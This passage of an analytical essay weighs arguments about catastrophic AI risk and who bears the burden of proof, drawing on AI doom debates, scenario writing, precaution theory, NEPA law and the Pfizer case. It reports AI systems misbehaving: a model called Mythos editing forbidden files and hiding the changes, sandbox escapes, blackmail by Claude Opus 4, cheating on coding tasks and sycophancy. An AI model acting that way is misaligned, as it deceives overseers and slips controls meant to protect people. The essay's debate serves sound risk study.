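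Kraus also notes that each obstacle in the story suggests a defence. Better security might prevent Sable from stealing a copy of itself, and cheaper AI systems could read its messages for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence would find another way. That claim about how much intelligence can achieve may be true, but Sable's success is not evidence for it, because they decide what works in the story.

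### Asking the doubter for a story

Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write a similarly detailed story in which everything goes well. They say such stories usually make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The *AI 2027* team made the same request in a friendlier way and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

Writing a detailed scenario can expose a bad assumption. Someone sure that governments will stop a dangerous AI may find that no government in the story has a reason to act first. A MIRI researcher thought that even the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* depended on "wildly optimistic miracles."

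But failing the exercise proves little. A detailed story of survival is improbable for the same reason as a detailed story of disaster, and a critic can find a weak step in either. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers not to reject their conclusion just because Sable's route is unlikely, so they can't reject a doubter's conclusion just because one route to safety is unlikely. The doubter may also have no particular story in mind and, as with the four protections, doesn't need one. Asking for a story is a fair way to find out what someone is assuming, but a doubter who declines to give one hasn't lost the argument.

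### Missing evidence

The harshest reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), whose authors run Mechanize, a company that critics accuse of helping to destroy the world. They complain that nearly every chapter of the book opens with a parable or is itself a story, which makes the premises hard to find, and that the book offers almost no evidence that AI will have goals alien to humanity. In the main chapter on this question, they counted about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an imaginary AI called Mink, but found effectively no research on real systems.

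Yudkowsky and Soares could answer the first complaint by listing their premises, which would leave the argument exactly as strong as before. Parables are a poor way to set out an argument, but a conclusion presented in one can still be true. The second complaint is more serious because it concerns the part of the book that is meant to justify the conclusion.

Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes no testable predictions about the systems that exist before superintelligence. They also say that it most naturally predicts that people would catch today's AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely or never happens. These objections conflict, because if the theory predicts such plots, their absence is evidence against it, and it is falsifiable. Barnett and colleagues seem to mean that Yudkowsky and Soares don't let such evidence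 count.

The book argues that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence that its goals are good. Companies train chatbots until they sound friendly, so a chatbot would sound friendly whatever its goals were. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. That is true of coworkers because people know a great deal about why their coworkers bring in cookies. They know much less about why an AI behaves as it does, and chatbots, unlike coworkers, were trained to seem friendly.

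The rules of probability do put one limit on the book's argument. If bad behaviour makes a theory more likely, good behaviour has to make it less likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that current training gives AI dangerous goals. They expect a certain test to catch the AI cheating with a probability of 90 percent if it does and 60 percent if it doesn't. If the AI cheats, the probability of dangerous goals becomes

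(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

and if it behaves well, the probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

People who would have cited the cheating must be willing to accept the second result too.

In their online material, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by AI, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on programming tasks, and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update. They say these are just what one would expect if AI had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are human vices, so the list is better evidence for human drives than for alien ones. They add that such incidents are rare.

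This reply weakens the claim that AI is "alien" more than it weakens the warning, because a powerful AI that cheated and blackmailed as some people do would still be dangerous. The rarity of the incidents is a better argument, at least for systems too weak to do lasting damage. But neither side's list of examples can settle the question, because both sides can explain nearly every item. They would learn more from behaviour that only one side had predicted.

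The tests of Mythos come closer to this, since they show how a much more capable model behaves. Researchers put it in a restricted computer environment and told it to try to get out. It escaped, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. Because it had been told to escape, this is evidence of ability, not of bad intentions. In another test, Mythos found a way to edit files that were off limits and then hid the changes, which nobody had asked it to do. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic classed this as reckless behaviour, meaning that the model had ignored the safety limits on its actions.

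Hiding the changes fits the book's warning that training produces behaviour nobody intended. It also fits the view of Barnett and colleagues, who expect future risks to look like faults in existing systems, such as flattery and gaming the measure of success. Mythos may have been covering up a shortcut rather than pursuing a secret aim. Even FutureSearch says Mythos had not reached the level of Agent-2, which could survive and copy itself if it escaped.

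The deeper disagreement is about whether people will get to learn from such incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that those ideas must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period when AI can resist control in some situations but can't take over. They compare such AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. Kraus also sees no proof of a sharp divide between the two stages Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

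Mythos seems to belong to that middle period. Anthropic held it back because it was dangerous, but it was still weak enough for its testers to catch it hiding something. This supports the expectation that there will be warnings, although a model that conceals what it has done makes the next warning harder to notice. If AI is already speeding up research as much as METR estimates, people will also have less time to learn from each warning. Kraus's verdict that the book is an intriguing case but "not a knockdown argument" still seems right. Kraus adds that it is too early for the sceptics to declare victory.

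### Using a story to test a policy

The *AI 2027* team has since proposed a use for scenarios that doesn't require them to come true. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks people who propose a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy improves the world. If they can't, the policy is probably flawed.

One example is a proposal that democratic countries develop advanced AI together. Hardly anyone objects until someone has to write down who would be in charge. Another is the plan to beat China in a race to build such AI. A writer who gets as far as the victory has to decide what the winner does in the year or so before China catches up, and many supporters of the race have no answer. Retraining programmes are a good response to machines that replace one kind of job, but a writer describing AI that can do every kind of office work soon has to consider what the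 workers should retrain for.

The project also found a mistake in a draft of its next scenario, in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development. The writers realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping its promise, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist yet. They added an emergency programme to develop it, which changed what they wanted governments to do first. The story was useful in this way even though it was no more likely to come true than before.

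The test is easier to pass than it looks, because the person proposing the policy also writes the story, and almost any law will succeed in a world built around it. The project suggests asking how far the story had to depart from the most likely future to make the policy matter. It also compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client may reasonably reject a bid without a blueprint, but having one doesn't mean the builder should get the job.

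A policy's failure on the test can also mislead. The project argues that a law making AI companies pay for the harm they cause would do little in the world of *AI 2027*, since a company about to lose control of Agent-4 would have more serious concerns than a lawsuit. But it admits that the law might work well if the main danger were criminals misusing AI. Someone who judged the law only by *AI 2027* would be assuming that *AI 2027* is the future that matters, which is what the critics dispute.

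Another of the project's questions is whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interest. A reader objected that political leaders often act on pride or impulse. Kokotajlo answered that a plan may rely on a leader behaving irrationally as long as its author gives a reason to expect it. That puts a modest burden of proof on the author, and only for that step of the story.

The project recognises that writing a scenario can make people too confident in it, and recommends policies that would work in several different futures. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, officials at GO-Science, the British government's science office, chose six major uncertainties about AI, combined them in different ways and wrote five contrasting stories. They left out any action by the British government so that policymakers could add a proposal to each story and see what changed. A policy that helps in four of the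 five stories is a better bet than one that helps only in the most vivid, and policymakers can identify such a policy without agreeing on which story is most likely.

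## Whether high stakes move the burden from those who warn to those who build

A government that can't tell which of several scenarios will come true may still decide that one of them is too terrible to risk. An opinion piece from Advisor Perspectives (2023) is sceptical of this reasoning and describes how people usually arrive at it. Someone asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and nobody can honestly answer "zero." The person then asks whether any chance of extinction, however small, doesn't call for great caution.

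Many people who accept that high stakes can justify acting on weak evidence also conclude that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe. That conclusion needs its own argument, because high stakes can reduce how much evidence is needed without changing who has to supply it.

### The argument from stakes

The first step has five parts:

1. A precaution is worth taking if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost.
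2. That expected harm is the probability of the disaster, times the size of the loss, times the share of the risk that the precaution removes.
3. An AI catastrophe would be an enormous loss.
4. Its probability isn't small enough to cancel out its size.
5. So an expensive precaution can be worth taking even if the catastrophe is unlikely.

Suppose the probability of human extinction from AI is 1 in 1,000, and a programme of safety tests would remove a tenth of that risk. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the tests would save, on average,

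0.001 × 0.1 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 lives

A government that spends up to $10 million to save one life should be willing to spend up to $8 trillion on the tests. If the probability of extinction were only 1 in a million, the tests would still be worth $8 billion.

The argument lowers the standard of proof for acting on a danger, but not for believing in it. It also depends on the figure of a tenth, which people discuss much less than the probability. If strict rules in one country drove the research to a more careless country, the rules would increase the risk, and higher stakes would then be a reason against them.

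### Naming a larger disaster

Without some check on the probability, anyone can win with this argument by describing something worse. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that the stranger is telling the truth. If the stranger threatens 10²² people, the expected number of deaths is 100, and preventing them is surely worth five dollars. If the listener hesitates, the stranger can threaten 10³⁰ people, which raises the expected number to 10 billion without any new evidence.

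Anna could do the same by claiming that her bacterium will eat every living thing on Earth. Ben's best answer is that the new claim needs new evidence, so he should lower the probability when she raises the stakes. If the probability falls as fast as the number of victims rises, she gains nothing, but the laws of probability don't guarantee this. Ben can also apply Hansson's test of opposite possibilities, since the stranger might be just as likely to kill all those people because someone paid him as because someone refused.

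Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, see a similar danger in the debate about AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares some of the arguments to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance that God exists is reason enough to believe, because hell lasts forever. Some people count everyone who might ever be born among the victims of extinction, which makes it outweigh every other problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers are right to be unmoved by appeals to infinite stakes. But they add that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1 percent risk would seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development.

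The comparison with the mugger doesn't apply to a 1 percent chance of disaster. People ignore the mugger because his story is absurdly improbable, but a 1 percent chance of a fire would be a good reason to leave a building. To reject the drastic measures, critics have to show that the 1 percent estimate is unfounded or that the measures wouldn't help.

### Precaution as a rule

Supporters of the precautionary principle want to be able to act without first settling how likely the harm is. A well-known version comes from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They agreed that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They added that the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear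 the burden of proof."

Under this rule, Ben's company has to argue first, and Whately's presumption against restrictions no longer protects it. But the statement sets no standard of proof, either for the evidence of a threat needed to trigger the rule or for the company's evidence of safety needed to satisfy it. If any describable danger counts as a threat, Anna can shift the burden just by telling her story.

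The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle combines a kind of damage, a degree of knowledge and a remedy. He showed that if the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require the remedy, the principle is self-defeating, because the remedy might also lead to a catastrophe. For example, a ban on the bacterium might lead towns to burn their plastic and poison the air, and a ban on AI might prevent the discovery of a drug that would have stopped the next plague. The same objection applies to Pascal's wager, since there might be a god who punishes believers.

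Philosophers have tried to repair the precautionary principle by requiring that a threat be minimally plausible. David Resnik proposed in 2003 that a threat should fit with what scientists already know, even if nobody can give it a probability. Daniel Steel, in a 2015 book, asked for a scientifically plausible mechanism and added a consistency test, which rules out a precaution if the version of the principle used to justify it would also forbid it. Stephen Gardiner's 2006 version applies only if people lack reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable and realistic, and people care little about what they could gain by taking the risk.

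These repairs exclude Manson's wild stories, but they also return part of the burden to the person who warns. Anna first has to show that the danger she warns of is plausible, and only then does the company have to show that its bacterium is safe. In court, Anna's duty would be called a burden of production.

AI meets some of Gardiner's conditions better than others. Nobody has reliable probabilities, and a model that hid forbidden changes from its testers gives some reason to take a loss of control seriously. But people care a great deal about the potential benefits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published in November 2026, cites treatments for disease and faster scientific discovery as reasons to keep building smarter AI. Anyone who gives those benefits much weight can't use Gardiner's version to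 support a complete ban.

### One decision or all of them

Even with an agreed threshold for plausibility, whether the principle calls for caution can depend on whether decision-makers judge one decision alone or many together. Vredenburgh takes this problem from the philosopher Johanna Thoma.

Suppose the company wants to put its bacterium into 500 landfills. Each landfill adds a 0.02 percent chance of ruining the region's water, and the region forbids anything with more than a 1 percent chance of doing so. If officials judge the landfills one at a time, they will approve every one. But the risk from all 500 is

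1 − 0.9998⁵⁰⁰ = 0.095

which is more than nine times the limit. The total passes 1 percent at the 51st landfill, whose owner can fairly object that it is no more dangerous than the first.

Vredenburgh argues that AI presents the same difficulty. Each slightly better model adds very little risk and promises large benefits. Someone who judges each release separately will therefore probably favor it, while someone who judges all the releases together will probably recommend caution. The principle doesn't determine whether to judge them separately or together, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the short-term view, as they have with climate change.

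The remaining hope is that an accident will frighten people into a ban without destroying them. Vredenburgh sees a moral problem here too, because a regulator who kept the safety rules loose to bring about such an accident would be using its victims as a mere means.

Much of the trouble comes from a fixed threshold. If ruined water would cost $500 million, each landfill's expected cost is 0.0002 × $500 million, or $100,000. Officials who approve only landfills with a net benefit above $100,000 will reach nearly the same decisions whether they consider one or all 500. This calculation doesn't help, though, if the harm comes from interactions among many systems, as in Vredenburgh's comparison with banks. Each AI company could then truthfully show that its own product adds almost no risk, and the danger would still grow. Someone would have to examine the whole system, which no single developer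 is in a position to do.

### What follows from not knowing

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the probability itself. They write that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, unlike someone who predicts the winner of a horse race. The government therefore needs a forecast it can justify to citizens who disagree.

Insurers forecast accidents from records of past ones, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There is no comparable theory for AI, so forecasts of extinction from AI rest on personal judgement. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade each other, and the median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 3 percent chance. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent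 or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38 percent.

A good track record can't settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Their scores differ only because of very rare events. If ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster will give, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows roughly as

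1 / ε⁴ = 1 / 0.01⁴ = 100,000,000

The calculation assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, still far more than anyone is likely to make. Someone who exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold can therefore spend a lifetime looking like an excellent forecaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of proof falls more heavily on people who want to restrict AI because they think the risk is high. Until those people defend their estimates, the two argue, governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can forecast these dangers, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make them worse. The reader also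 asked why policies shouldn't have to help if the risk is high, too.

The reader is right about the forecast, but the point about legitimacy doesn't depend on it. A state can owe people reasons for restricting them, regardless of how the restrictions would affect the risk. It may also owe reasons to the people it leaves exposed to that risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor say little about them. Their advice that governments should prefer superforecasters to AI experts, if they must listen to someone, also looks weaker now that the AI experts have been better at predicting AI progress, although that skill may not extend to predicting extinction.

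Past data can mislead in the other direction too. The blogger titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that estimate would describe current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argued that society "should take the plunge" with AI because nobody can foresee its effects, just as nobody at the start of the printing press foresaw what it would lead to. He recommended "radical agnosticism," on which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued that people worried about AI had to make a more convincing case and were too ready to give the state more power.

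The blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, used the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for concluding that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander (2023) imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. People would not be reassured by their inability to predict what it would do.

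In one of three attempts to make sense of Cowen's argument, Alexander suggests that disasters that kill everyone may be so rare that the burden is on anyone who predicts one. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming. But Alexander replies that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human-like one about a dozen times, and the earlier one has always died out. Where the burden falls therefore depends on which set of cases someone chooses.

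If extinction gets a 1 percent chance because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes, then people could lower the estimated risk from the starship just by thinking of more peaceful reasons for its visit. The last option is to treat a claim as false until someone proves it. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

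Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is to assign a probability of 50 percent. But as with the four ways to survive, the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, so ignorance doesn't support a high number any more than a low one.

Cowen had a better argument that Alexander's reply doesn't address. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so nobody can keep things as they are. On this view, comparing AI to a plane that might not land safely is misleading, because it suggests that we can stay on the ground. If he is right, neither side can claim a presumption in favour of the status quo. But this doesn't show that going faster is better than going slower. Cowen also expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can foresee its effects.

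### Making developers show that AI is safe

The case for putting the burden on developers begins with their control of the evidence. A company knows more about its system than outsiders do and decides who may test it. If outsiders have to prove danger, the company gains by not looking for problems, because it wins by default when there is no evidence. It also keeps the profits but shares the losses from a failure with everyone else. These reasons apply to ordinary products such as heaters too, but high stakes strengthen them because nobody could compensate the victims of an AI catastrophe.

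In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement puts nearly all of the burden on the builders. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. If scientists remain divided, the ban stays. The requirement for public support concerns who has the right to accept the risk rather than evidence of safety, since the public might reject a safe technology or welcome a dangerous one.

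Altman and Brockman proposed something less strict a year later. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. It says it paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" after an AI agent escaped from a restricted environment.

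Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed or what would happen to one that didn't. This is a serious gap, because a burden of proof works only if somebody can rule that a party has failed to meet it. If a company decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient, it has to give reasons, but nobody can reject them. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea, since a regulator could adopt the same two principles, but Downes is right that the current text would let a company act without limits.

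Choosing the measure is also hard. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures on a version of this measure and welcomed cooperation. But he pointed out that it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could become much more capable through that stage without crossing a limit based on perplexity, so its maker would never have to show that it was safe.

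In a note about Anthropic's figures on how much of the company's research AI now does, Narayanan argues that people can stay in control while AI does most of the tasks, as long as they oversee enough of the process. AI that improves itself in a closed loop, without people, would upset this balance, and he thinks it is arguably a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power. He doesn't think the figures show that such a loop is close. But a rule against something that hasn't happened yet would still be a precaution, so he and those who warn now disagree partly about which process should move the burden of proof to those who build.

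### What the burden would cost

A restriction deprives people of the benefits of whatever it prevents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recall in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They argue that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it comes before any demonstrated harm, falls on people other than those who would do the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures.

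They also expect restrictions on AI to grow. Governments can limit nuclear weapons partly by controlling enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals catch up within months. Keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore require licences for new models and perhaps control over published research. They would rather governments helped hospitals and power companies repair their software, and made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. These measures would help whether or not the danger came from AI, but they are better suited to defending against people who misuse AI than against an AI that escapes control, because nobody knows which defences would stop something much more intelligent than the people who designed them.

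Developers might also face a standard that nobody can meet. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its maker can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million failure-free tests that resemble real use. If the danger comes only from AI powerful enough to take over, testing it safely may be impossible. The Statement's demand for consensus could then amount to a permanent ban. Some of the Statement's supporters would accept that, because they think nobody should build a machine without a demonstrated way to control it.

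The formula for the man on the ladder gives an idea of how sure a company should be that its AI is safe. If a catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as success would be good, the company should be 99.9 percent sure. If it would be only 19 times as bad, 95 percent is enough. A short delay, like the second liner, needs less evidence of danger than a ban. On the day OpenAI made its proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

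Another objection is that AI companies profit from the discussion. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares them to cigarette companies, whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead draw attention to a remote catastrophe, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. In March 2023 some executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. By September the president of the European Commission was warning about extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules, and the Commission later pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European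 Union's main law on AI.

The sequence of events fits the charge but doesn't prove it. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives are more likely to have noticed how well the story worked than to have planned it together, and politicians could have had other reasons to weaken the law. Some of the people who warn are researchers with nothing to sell.

The history of tobacco is also a strong argument for making companies prove that their products are safe. Critics of cigarettes had the burden of proof, so every doubt helped the manufacturers, who could keep asking for more research. If the manufacturers had needed to prove that smoking was safe before selling cigarettes, the same doubts would have kept cigarettes off the market. A similar binding rule for AI could cover deepfakes as well as extinction, and companies that only wanted to distract regulators would have little reason to support it.

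## What courts, regulators and scientists have required of disaster scenarios

For several years, American government agencies, unlike cigarette makers, had to write and publish a disaster scenario when they lacked important information about the harm their projects might do.

### The worst case in American environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed in January 1970, requires federal agencies to publish a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, wrote binding rules for these statements. If important information about possible harm was missing, the agency had to obtain it unless the cost was exorbitant. If the agency went ahead without the information, it had to include a "worst case analysis" in the statement and indicate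 how probable the worst case was.

Opponents of a project therefore did not have to prove anything, because a gap in the agency's knowledge was enough to create the duty, however unlikely the disaster. In 1983 the Council proposed a minimum probability. Critics said this would weaken the study of improbable but severe disasters, and the Council withdrew the proposal.

A worst case also has no natural limit. In a footnote to *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated a common complaint that anyone can "conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another variable. Pascal's mugger does the same when he raises the number of victims. Each addition makes the story worse and less probable, and the rule set no stopping point. The risk researcher Paul Slovic told the Council on Environmental Quality that nobody knew how to do a worst-case analysis.

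The Council replaced the rule in 1986 (Federal Register, 1986). Under the new version, an agency that couldn't get the information had to say what was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the existing credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the possible harm by methods that scientists generally accept. It still had to consider low-probability catastrophes, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support, was "not based on pure conjecture" and stayed within the "rule of reason." Courts had excused agencies under the rule of reason from discussing remote and highly speculative consequences.

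Someone asked the Council whether scientific credibility now determined if an agency had any duty at all. The Council answered that missing information still triggered the duty, and that credibility was the test for the evidence in the analysis. The burden of proof thus stayed with the agency, and only the standard for the document's contents changed. The evidence had to include "responsible opposing views", so an agency couldn't cite only the experts who agreed with it. But agencies no longer had to state how probable the harm was, and the Council only encouraged them to do so when they had reliable data. A reader deciding whether to accept a risk needs that figure most when the data are poor.

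If a federal agency had to approve the bacterium, it would have included the danger to water pipes that Anna described in its analysis once a laboratory reported that the bacterium ate pipe material. The agency would probably have excluded her claim that several countries would lose their water as conjecture.

*Robertson* tested whether agencies still had to follow the 1978 rule after its repeal. The Forest Service wanted to allow a ski resort on Sandy Butte, an unspoiled mountain in Washington State, with up to 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers at a time. Local opponents sued, and an appeals court held that if the Forest Service couldn't properly assess the effect on a herd of mule deer, it had to describe the worst case. The court believed the rule had only written down what judges already required.

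The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in May 1989. Earlier judges had required agencies to describe environmental effects despite uncertainty, but had not required a worst-case analysis. The Court added that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." The Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer in the herd, as long as it had studied the loss and told the public. It did not have to prove that the resort was safe. According to HistoryLink, the developers gave up in 1995 for financial and logistical reasons.

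While the Court was preparing its opinion, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. A law journal article, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, calls the timing ironic. An earlier dispute about the rule, over a tanker losing its whole cargo at a planned oil port, made it more so. But the spill is a weak argument for the old rule. Tankers were already known to run aground, so the 1986 version covered such a spill too. A stronger argument would be a disaster that agencies would have considered under the old rule but left out under the new one for lack of credible evidence.

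Neither version is in force today. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order under which the Council had written its rules. The Council decided that it probably had no power to bind other agencies without that order, and it repealed the rules. The repeal took effect on April 11, 2025, according to *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies. The Council made the repeal final in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), after receiving about 108,000 submissions from the public, most of them form letters.

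Each agency now writes its own procedures, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* is a nonbinding model for them. Under the template, an agency that lacks information and can't get it at a reasonable cost only has to say so. The template has no clause about improbable catastrophes. It defines an effect as reasonably foreseeable if a person of ordinary prudence would take it into account, which could cover some improbable catastrophes, since prudent people insure their houses against fire. But under the template, agencies should also generally ignore effects that are "the product of a lengthy causal chain."

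The number of steps in a scenario is a poor guide to its probability. A chain of ten steps that each have a 99 percent chance has about a 90 percent chance of being completed, while a chain of two steps that each have a 10 percent chance has a 1 percent chance. An agency that strictly followed the advice to reject scenarios with many steps would drop the first chain and might study the second.

*Decoding Agencies' New NEPA Procedures* (Martin and Perls, 2025) compares an earlier draft of the template with the 1978 rules. The draft left out the instruction that agencies consider whether a project involved "unique or unknown risks". It also left out the ban on segmenting, which means splitting a project into small parts so that each looks harmless. A company with 500 landfills could benefit from the lack of a ban.

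NEPA still requires agencies to use reliable data and to describe reasonably foreseeable effects. But in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" over what their statements cover, as Scarlett notes. This will make it harder to win a lawsuit claiming that an agency ignored an unlikely catastrophe.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

European judges had to decide what evidence a regulator needs before it can ban something. Farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, withdrew permission to use four of these antibiotics in feed, including Pfizer's virginiamycin.

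The ministers feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to virginiamycin, that the resistance would spread to bacteria in people, and that related medicines would then stop working in hospitals. But their own scientific committee had reviewed the Danish evidence and concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. Pfizer asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban.

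The company first asked the court to suspend the ban while the case was pending. According to a press release from the European Court of Justice, the court's president refused in 1999 because nobody could rule out the transfer of resistance, and the consequences for public health would be very serious. "Cannot be ruled out" is close to the weakest possible standard, but the order applied only until the case was decided.

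The final judgment, the Court of First Instance's *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), set a higher standard. The authorities did not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk was real or of how serious it would be, but they could not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (both quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case).

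The judges placed the burden of proof on the authorities. The ministers had to show that they had assessed the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allowed, and that they had enough scientific evidence to conclude that virginiamycin endangered human health. They could reject their own committee's advice only for reasons at least as scientific as the committee's. They could not ban a product merely because its maker had failed to prove that the risk was zero. The Wingspread statement, by contrast, put the burden on whoever proposes an activity.

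The ministers met this standard. Scientists had found resistant bacteria in farm animals, and a Danish study in live rats suggested that resistance could pass between bacteria in the gut. It was also clear what would happen to patients if the medicines failed. Nobody had shown that virginiamycin in feed had already made a patient's infection untreatable. The court did not require the authorities to wait for that proof, and it rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a case summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The EU banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters from 2006.

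The two halves of the standard leave a wide range between them, since evidence can be more than conjecture and still be thin. An advocate of a ban can argue from evidence within that range, as the authorities did in this case. They had some evidence for each step in their scenario, but not for all the steps occurring together.

### Colliders and the end of the Earth

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, which smashes gold nuclei together. A reader of *Scientific American* wrote to ask whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned another speculative possibility, a strangelet. This hypothetical lump of matter would contain strange quarks, particles that ordinary matter lacks. Under some assumptions, it could turn everything it touched into more of itself.

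Nobody had evidence that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would cause a disaster, but the laboratory asked four physicists to investigate. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek (1999) examined strangelets, black holes and a collapse of empty space into a lower energy state. They found that the strangelet scenario required several unlikely things at once. The collider would have to produce a strangelet, which would have to be stable and negatively charged. Theory suggested that the charge would be positive, in which case the strangelet would repel the nuclei around it.

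Their other argument relied on evidence from cosmic rays rather than a theory of strangelets. These fast particles from space have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than a collider can reach. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a moon, they should have done so already.

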